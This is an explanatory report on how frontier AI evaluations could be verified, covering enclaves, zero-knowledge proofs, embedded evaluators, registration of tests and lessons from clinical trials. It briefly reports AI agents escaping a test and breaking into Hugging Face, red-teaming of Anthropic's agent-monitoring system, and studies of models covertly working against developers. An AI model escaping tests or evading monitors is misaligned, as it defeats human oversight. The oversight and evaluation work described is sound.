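One way to give outside investigators controlled access is to use a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't normally read it.

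1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that loads a model, asks the questions, grades the answers and outputs only a score. Both read its source code.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, and the tester publishes a hash of the test. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
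3. The enclave loads the program. The chip then signs a statement of exactly which program it is running, using a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. Each side checks that signature. Only then does it send its files, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
5. The program confirms that the files match the published hashes, runs the test and outputs the score and both hashes under the chip's signature.

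Anyone can now verify that a known program produced a score of, say, 71 per cent when run on weights and questions identified by their fingerprints. The developer never saw the questions, so the tester can use them again next year.

The technology has had at least one trial with a frontier developer. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, tested its PySyft framework with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trial covered only small systems that were not in production. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools in general need to become more efficient on large computations.

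A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights, called a commitment. Running a model amounts to a very long series of additions and multiplications, which the developer writes out as equations. It runs the model on the questions and computes a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and, under those equations, gives the stated answers. The tester can check the proof much faster than it could re-run the model, and learns nothing else about the weights. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

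The developer has to see the questions to run the model, though, so the basic method hides only the weights. Still, if the tester reveals the questions only after the developer has published its commitment, the developer can't train the tested model on them first. Hiding the questions as well takes further layers of encryption, and the proof alone requires far more computation than running the model. If the proof multiplied the cost by 1,000, a test like Astra's $26,098 run on ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $26 million.

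Either kind of certificate would leave several things unproved. It identifies the weights that were tested, but customers may be using different ones, unless the company also serves its product from enclaves or an auditor compares the two. If the questions leaked, the model may have learned them before the test. The developer could also have run the program ten times with different settings and published the best result, so the tester would need a count of all runs. Agents are harder to certify than question-answering models because they use browsers, code and other tools, which make the program that both sides have to inspect larger. The enclave version also depends on the chip's manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody having broken into the chip, which is a real concern if the machine is in the developer's own data centre.

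A valid certificate doesn't make a test valid. If the original FrontierMath had run in an enclave, every score would have had a valid signature even though many of the problems were faulty. The scores would still describe only performance on that test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

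### Evaluators inside the company

Many safety claims now concern what happens inside an AI developer, such as how well it supervises the AI agents that do its research. Certifying a test score would not help verify those claims. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would usually work on site, as bank and nuclear inspectors have long done.

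Evaluators had carried out two such assessments by September 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. In July and August, people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how the company's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This team couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. It also had so much material to analyze that it had to delegate much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

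The first assessment shows what a single person can find with good access. The second is better evidence of how much access and staffing matter. Both were short, closer in duration to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, though the evaluators saw things that no tester with only API access could.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee level" access. Six days later an industry group published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed. It sets five conditions:

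- Evaluators must be independent of the company, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to speak to the board and to publish their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only to protect specified interests such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
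- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators need funding that would survive such results.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations.

OpenAI signed its first contracts on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the task, the assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training and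 evaluation data and technical documents.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' view that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

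*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted without being forced to, but concludes that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That is correct on the terms NPR describes, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to each other. The contracts also fall short of the Forum's fifth condition. People from METR and Transluce had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and both organisations evidently decided that partial access was better than none. That may be reasonable, but it makes the minimum look negotiable.

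The assignments have another, less noticed gap. All four concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None includes checking OpenAI's capability claims, such as the benchmark scores in its launch announcements, although some assessors may have access to the source code and evaluation data. Asking one assessor to check a sample of published scores would take little extra work and would come close to what the medical critics asked for.

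### Who pays and who may publish

Developers still do most of their own testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that developers had run 68 per cent themselves. The same few outside organisations work with different developers, and developers fund some of the organisations that evaluate them.

Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is paying for the work itself. It has said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, as CNBC (2026) reports. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, but it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

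Refusing payment removes only one kind of dependence. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that assessors may own shares in a company they used to work for or hope for a job at one they are assessing. They cite as a warning the auditor Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still go easy on a client to be invited back. A non-profit that charges nothing faces the same pressure, because it needs a developer's permission to study unreleased models.

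*FLARE-AI* (2026) ranks evaluators by independence, from a company's own staff (first party) to those it contracts (second party) to those with no such tie (third party). The embedded evaluators are closer to second parties, regardless of how press releases describe them. The Michigan doctors who tested Epic's sepsis model and published their findings were third parties, as was Epoch when it re-ran the released o3. They didn't need permission, but they could test only systems already in use. So far, the evaluators with the deepest access to frontier models have had the least freedom. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies largely decide who does the work and who pays, and they also influence what outsiders assess and publish.

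Publication terms may matter more than money. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would see each report first and could redact sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. The evaluator would then state whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report on the pace of work at the company, so readers need to know whether the omission affects that report's conclusions.

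### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. A few weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about such conversations.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property,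 which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had contacted outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also disclosed that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported it to an executive, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* recounts.

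OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered. It also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it has never fired anyone for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement, in which OpenAI also promises contracts with outside assessors within weeks. OpenAI kept that promise, and the four assessors include METR, which Korbak had feared the company would drop.

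Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and they say it never told them either. Even if the dismissals were justified, they are likely to make other employees more careful around the evaluators who were about to arrive. Written rules on what staff may tell an assessor would protect both sides, because employees could show that a conversation was allowed and the company could show which rule someone had broken.

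### What companies do with the findings

Even if an investigator has good access, finds a serious problem and publishes it, the developer may do nothing. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count how often that happens. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings.

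They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

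They found no such response to 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. They documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 per cent, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86 per cent includes cases where a developer fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of problems that companies ignored. Companies have decent reasons to keep some fixes quiet, since describing a new filter can help people get round it. If they had silently fixed half of the 154, the share of significant findings without a fix would be 43 per cent, which is still high, but nobody knows the real proportion. Deciding what is "proportionate" also takes judgement, and Casper has co-written several of the papers that call for more outside access. The count does support the narrower conclusion that when an evaluator publishes a serious finding,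 outsiders can rarely tell whether the company did anything about it.

The US Food and Drug Administration can make drug companies answer its questions. When it learns of a new safety risk and tells a company that a drug's label should change, the company has 30 days to submit a new label or explain why it isn't needed. If the agency rejects the explanation, it can order the change and fine a company that refuses. Before a drug reaches the market, the agency can simply withhold approval until the company has dealt with its questions.

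METR and Apollo have no such power, and an embedded evaluator whose advice a company ignores can do little except publish or leave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest a voluntary substitute, in which the developer would make a senior employee responsible for the findings, send unresolved ones to its board and publish a plan stating which recommendations it will adopt. A public list that marked each finding as fixed, disputed or still open would also help. The list need not describe the fixes, and anyone repeating the Belfer Center's count could use it to avoid mistaking an unannounced fix for an ignored finding.

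## Registration and mandatory reporting

The Belfer Center could count only the findings that evaluators had published. If a developer runs a test and doesn't report the result, outsiders can't count it, and the developer's system card could be misleading even if every figure in it is accurate.

Medicine uses registration to expose unreported results and reporting standards to make reported results more complete. Researchers register a study by publicly recording its design and the outcomes it will measure before they run it, so anyone can later see whether a result is missing. Reporting standards call for details such as the training settings that Google left out of its mammogram paper. They don't replace registration, because a developer could report one test in full without disclosing nineteen others that it ran and dropped.

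### The best of twenty

Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a model, each of which would correctly answer exactly 50 per cent of a very large pool of questions. The developer gives them all a 200-question test drawn from that pool and publishes only the highest score.

Each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.54 percentage points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant will score about 6.6 points too high, and the developer will announce a model that gets 56.6 per cent. An auditor who re-marked that variant's answers would confirm the figure.

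| Variants tested | Expected excess, 200 questions | Expected excess, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | 2.5 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a developer doesn't need dozens to get an inflated score. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a developer would prefer a low score, the lowest of the 20 scores would be 6.6 points too low.

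These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent, which usually overstates the problem. All 20 variants answer the same 200 questions, so if those questions happen to be easy, every score rises together, which doesn't increase the excess from picking the highest. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). It falls to 4.7 points when ρ is 0.5 and to 2.1 points when ρ is 0.9.

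Real variants also differ in ability, so it makes sense to pick the best one. Suppose their true success rates vary by as much as the chance errors do, with a standard deviation of 3.54 points. If the errors are independent, the winner will score about 9.3 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will reflect greater ability. The developer could estimate that half by retesting the winner on new questions. This would correct the published score, but readers still wouldn't know how many other variants the developer had tried.

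Developers can also choose which test results to report. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will probably lead on about ten. Each developer could then publish a launch table listing only the benchmarks on which its own model leads.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found that some developers were testing many unreleased variants under false names.

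Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

To measure what a developer could gain from this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other companies or groups ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

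Arena, which runs the leaderboard, correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped. The intervals extend about 21 points either way. If they are 95 per cent intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who picks the best of many variants is exploiting this noise. If 27 identical models had errors of that size, the highest score would be a little over 20 points too high.

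The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These can't both be right for the same set-up. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The objection to the simulation is fair, and 100 points seems far too high for chance alone.

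Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer that submits models to the leaderboard and had complained that its models appeared too rarely. They disclosed this. Arena needs developers to keep submitting models.

In its first public reply, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the reply skipped the main point. A company that can submit dozens of models and release the highest-scoring one has an incentive to game the leaderboard, and the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how good the company is at building models.

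Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants anonymously, withdraw them and receive the results privately. If a developer later releases one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This corrects the inflated score, but slowly if Arena pools old and new votes, since an equal number of new votes would only halve the excess. Readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

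The policy is stricter for models already on sale. Once Arena starts testing one, it completes the test without pausing and publishes the score whether or not the developer likes it, which comes close to registration. Singh and colleagues wanted the same rule for private variants, along with a public limit on how many can be tested at once, such as three.

### Trial registration in the United States

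Clinical researchers face similar temptations, and American law has required them to register many trials since 2007. The law covers trials in which researchers assign people to a drug, biological product or medical device regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It exempts phase 1 drug trials, small device feasibility studies and all observational studies. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that these exemptions cover most of the more than 500,000 studies in the public registry in July 2024.

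A trial's sponsor must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and submit summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, roughly when the researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* adds that the Declaration of Helsinki, an international code of research ethics, has called for registration since 2008. Readers can compare the registered outcomes with the published ones to see whether the researchers changed them after looking at the data.

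Many sponsors still don't comply. In 2026, the FDA found no results in the registry for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were overdue and highly likely to fall under the law. On 30 March, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The agency believes companies often hold back unfavourable results, which makes drugs look safer and more effective than they are.

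*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine, adjusted for inflation, at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. But the FDA had not collected any fines by April 2026, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance only in 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, which had published its results behind a paywall two years earlier but had not put them in the registry. Acceleron added them after the FDA threatened a fine. Another company, Ocugen, submitted its missing data within the 30 days the agency allowed.

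*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more letters, to Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. The cases of Acceleron and Ocugen suggest that a specific threat works well even if the FDA never carries it out, but two companies are a small sample, and it threatens very few of those that are late.

Many trials appear to break the reporting law, but the FDA could calculate the rate, 29.6 per cent, only because sponsors had registered them. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute also uses the registry to run a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists overdue trials by sponsor and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. It began doing so because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance. Nobody can make a similar list of unreported tests of frontier models.

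Registry entries can also be too vague to help. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (*Trends in AI and Human-AI Interaction in Clinical Trials*, 2026) searched the registry for trials involving AI and found 5,828 records. They used GPT-5.5 to sort the records, and it classified 958 as making no real use of AI. In a sample of 100 records, the model and the human reviewers disagreed on 30. For 23 of those, they agreed that the trial used AI but disagreed on whether any patient or doctor interacted with it.

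Some of these disagreements are probably the model's mistakes, but human reviewers also struggled. At least one abstained in nine instances, and some entries used terms such as "deep learning" in one field and only "automated software" in another. A registry of AI tests would need separate fields for the model version, the harness and the scoring rule, because developers who describe a test in their own words may leave out details a checker needs.

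### Checklists for reported results

Medical journals use checklists to get these details into papers. CONSORT-AI lists what researchers should report about a completed randomised trial of an AI system, and SPIRIT-AI does the same for a trial's plan. Both cover, for example, whether people handled the system's input data and what expertise they needed. Woolley and colleagues cite evidence that published trials still don't fully follow CONSORT-AI. They also cite research which found that studies of digital and wearable devices often don't state which version of a product they tested.

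The closest equivalent for frontier models is STREAM, a checklist for tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with advice from 23 experts, some of them from frontier developers. Much of it concerns facts that a developer could supply in a few lines, such as:

- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
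- how testers tried to draw out the model's best performance
- the number of questions, the number of runs and the margin of error
- who wrote the grading criteria, and how often the graders agreed
- who the human comparison group were and how the testers recruited them

STREAM also asks which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. Anthropic's report on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did not specify such results for CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel weapons. However, STREAM's first version covers benchmark tests and gives only preliminary guidance on exercises with human participants, which Anthropic used. STREAM also asks what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. Other items cover how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about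 them.

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer show them only to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. This works for missing details, but STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so the report of a bad test could still get full marks.

EvalCards, a more general format, summarizes the main facts about a model's evaluation in a short standard form. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues proposed it in *EvalCards* (2025), based on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. For each ability, a developer gives the benchmark, score, metric and prompting method. The card also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues want each card to come with a way to challenge its claims, a named team that must respond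 and a deadline for its decision.

The researchers tried the format on existing models, and the gaps were easy to see. On the card for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, 6 of the 11 benchmark results have no metric, and the sections on safety tests and outside assessments are blank. A blank may mean that the developer never ran a test, or that it published the result somewhere the researchers didn't look, but readers know what to ask about. The same gap is much easier to miss in an ordinary system card, which each company arranges as it likes.

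Neither EvalCards nor STREAM would have revealed Meta's private model variants. EvalCards has space only for the results a developer chooses to report. STREAM includes the number of runs, which would expose repeated attempts with one model but not attempts with other variants.

### Weaker evidence, weaker claims

Developers can't publish everything, for the reasons discussed earlier. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the strength of a safety claim should depend on who has been able to check it. They define three levels of disclosure for papers submitted to NeurIPS.

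| Disclosure | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no serious risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a re-run | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for each redaction | Strong but qualified conclusions |
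| Restricted | Even confidential review is too risky | The claim and the reasons for withholding its evidence | Background only; it cannot justify a release or show that a model is below a danger threshold |

For each safety claim, authors would choose a level and state which model version they tested, the test environment, which other components were running, and how uncertain the result is. Reviewers could reject the chosen level. A paper could be rejected outright if its author claimed to need controlled review without a good-faith reason.

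For example, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, based partly on a report-writing exercise in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Under the proposal, Anthropic would list the feasibility scores and the conclusion about CB-2 as separate claims, because the scores are results of the exercise, while the conclusion helps to justify releasing the model.

Anthropic could probably publish the scoring rules, the number of graders and the threshold. The participants' reports might contain useful ideas for a weapon, so those would go to a confidential panel. Anthropic would also have to state whether the participants used the released model or an earlier checkpoint, and with which safeguards. If the panel could read the reports, check the grades and compare them with a threshold fixed beforehand, Anthropic could keep its conclusion, with qualifications.

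If no qualified outsider could see the reports, Anthropic could still publish that none scored above 3 out of 10, but it could not use that result to claim that the model is below CB-2. If Anthropic has no numerical threshold, it would have to explain how its staff reached their judgement. A panel could then assess the reasoning but not reproduce it.

This seems a good rule, since it lets a company keep a secret but not use it as evidence. But NeurIPS is a weak place to enforce it, because developers publish system cards on their own websites on launch day and a conference takes months to review a paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company report lacks. That may be true of research papers, but a launch doesn't depend on peer review. Their pilot would also handle at most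 five papers a year under confidential review. Journalists, customers and governments could apply the same rule to system cards without waiting for a conference to adopt it.

### What disclosure laws ask for

Governments have begun to require some of this reporting. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, so a regulator may see material that the public does not.

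California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

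Both laws impose reporting duties, but neither, as passed, created a public register of planned tests. If a developer assessed a risk four times and summarised only the most reassuring result, the summary might well be misleading under SB 53, but California's attorney general would first have to learn about the other three assessments. The duties also concern serious risks, so a developer can leave a poor coding benchmark result out of its launch table without breaching them.

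Some developers promise more than this. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic's April 2026 policy commits the company to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to giving outside reviewers a private version. A company can change such a policy at any time, and the policy covers what Anthropic writes in a report, so readers would still have no list of tests to compare the report with.

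### What developers could register

Developers test checkpoints throughout training, often to find bugs or choose settings. If every run had a public entry, the important ones would be hard to find. American law exempts phase 1 trials from registration, and an AI registry could similarly leave out routine development tests. It could cover any test whose result the developer means to use in a public claim or a decision to release a model.

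*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal from EvalCards, asks whether evaluators published a verifiable plan before they finished building a test. The plan should state what the test will measure, what claims it is meant to support, what access to the model it needs and how the evaluators will select or exclude tasks. A developer's entry for a particular run would need a few more details:

- the checkpoint, or a rule for choosing it
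- the harness, effort setting, safeguards and number of attempts
- the scoring rule and the result that would contradict the claim
- a date for publishing the result, whatever it is

An entry registered before testing would have settled some of the doubts about OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI would have had to specify the effort settings and a rule for tasks that triggered Fable's fallback model. It could still have chosen settings that favoured Astra, but readers would know it had chosen them before seeing the scores.

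When a developer plans a test, it may not yet know which checkpoint it will release. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes registering a rule for choosing the model instead. The researchers tested 14 existing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 11 configurations each, and registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026. Their rule was to test mid-range conversational models that these four companies released after that date, excluding small and special-purpose versions.

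Six models qualified. The researchers ran the main test on the first, Grok 4.20, and used the other five to check whether the result held for later releases. They could not have adjusted their protocol to suit models that didn't yet exist. A developer could use a similar rule by committing to test "the version we release to customers" or every version it considers for release.

The deadlines would have to be much shorter than in medicine. A researcher who registers a five-year trial three weeks after enrolling the first patient can't yet know how it will end. But a developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, so if a registry allowed a three-week delay, developers would mostly register tests they had already passed. They would have to register each test before first running it. They would also have to report results at launch, because 12 months later they may have replaced the model several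 times. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

Developers will object that a public plan would reveal to competitors what they are building and when they expect to finish. A sealed entry would address most of this concern. The developer would write the plan and give the registry its hash, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. At launch, the developer would publish the plan, and anyone could check it against the hash. The registry would publish the number of sealed entries from each company and list any still unopened after a deadline, so a developer could not quietly abandon a test that went badly.

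The most serious difficulty is that a developer can run the test privately before sealing its plan. A drug company can hardly run a secret trial on 2,000 patients before deciding whether to register a real one, because hospitals, ethics committees and the patients would know about it, and it might cost many millions of dollars. But an AI developer can run its own benchmark on 20 variants, register a test of the highest scorer the next morning and then repeat the run. It would have followed every registry rule, but the winner's score on those 200 questions would still be about 6.6 points too high.

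Registration works best with questions the developer has never seen. If a third party holds the test and runs it once on the registered model, earlier practice on other questions won't inflate the score by chance. The developer can still choose a good model, which is what customers want. A registry entry is much less useful for an internal test that the developer can repeat freely, unless someone outside can inspect the logs and count the earlier runs.

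### Who would notice a missing result

Arena knows how many variants each company has submitted, and any organisation that runs a hidden test could publish a similar count without revealing the scores or describing the models. A statement such as "The developer tested 27 versions, and this is the score of the one it released" would be enough for a reader to treat a narrow lead with suspicion. Singh and colleagues had to estimate the number by collecting battles over several months, and they consider their estimate conservative.

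Outsiders have no similar view of tests that a developer writes and runs itself. An embedded evaluator with access to the run logs could compare them with the system card, and an employee might notice an omission. A registry is attractive because it lets outsiders do some of this checking. The Bennett Institute, for example, can see that a trial is overdue without access to the drug company.

Developers could get part of the same benefit without a registry by committing to report a fixed list of tests for each new model. They would give notice, with a reason, before dropping a test. Anyone could then compare two system cards to see whether a test was missing. OpenAI publicly explained why it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, and this rule would make that normal practice. A developer would also find it harder to report only the ten benchmarks out of 20 on which its latest model happens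 to lead.

The list would not reveal a new test that a developer tried once and dropped because the result was bad. It could also become outdated, with developers reporting scores on tests that every good model passes. But developers could adopt it with their next release, and outsiders could check compliance in a few minutes.

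## Trials that measure real effects

A developer could register every test and publish every score without anyone learning what people can do with the model. Medical software poses the same problem when researchers test it on stored cases. No doctor acts on its output, so the researchers can't find out how often doctors would follow a wrong warning or ignore a correct one, as Warren and colleagues' arbitration panels sometimes did.

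In a prospective trial, researchers put a system into use and follow what happens from then on. If they also randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, the two groups should differ only by chance and by the system.

Most medical AI has not reached this stage. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, 2026) used language models to find and sort 8,532 AI studies in the American trial registry. Only 30.5 per cent assigned participants at random. In 38 per cent, researchers tested systems on past data, and in another 21 per cent they ran the system silently on live cases, as Kelly and colleagues did in London.

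### The Swedish screening trial

An interval cancer is one that screening missed and that is found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with such cancers. Two radiologists then checked whether the system had marked the right place. The study could show that the software might have caught a cancer, but not that a radiologist would have acted on the mark. Because all the women had cancer, it also couldn't show how many healthy women the software would have flagged.

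Lång and other researchers tested the idea on live screening in the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the final group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872. The software, Transpara, sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

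*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim check for harm, which found no decline in cancer detection among the first 80,033 women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main outcome in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table also includes the final detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

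| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers, and counted a rise of up to 20 per cent as acceptable. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper limit is just inside the margin, so the method is probably not much worse on this measure, but the trial didn't establish that it is better. Although the trial included more than 100,000 women, the result is based on only about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other.

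The gain in sensitivity is more convincing, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78 per cent. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The expert panel took this as a sign of real benefit, although some slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm also fit this description. These outcomes do not measure deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent.

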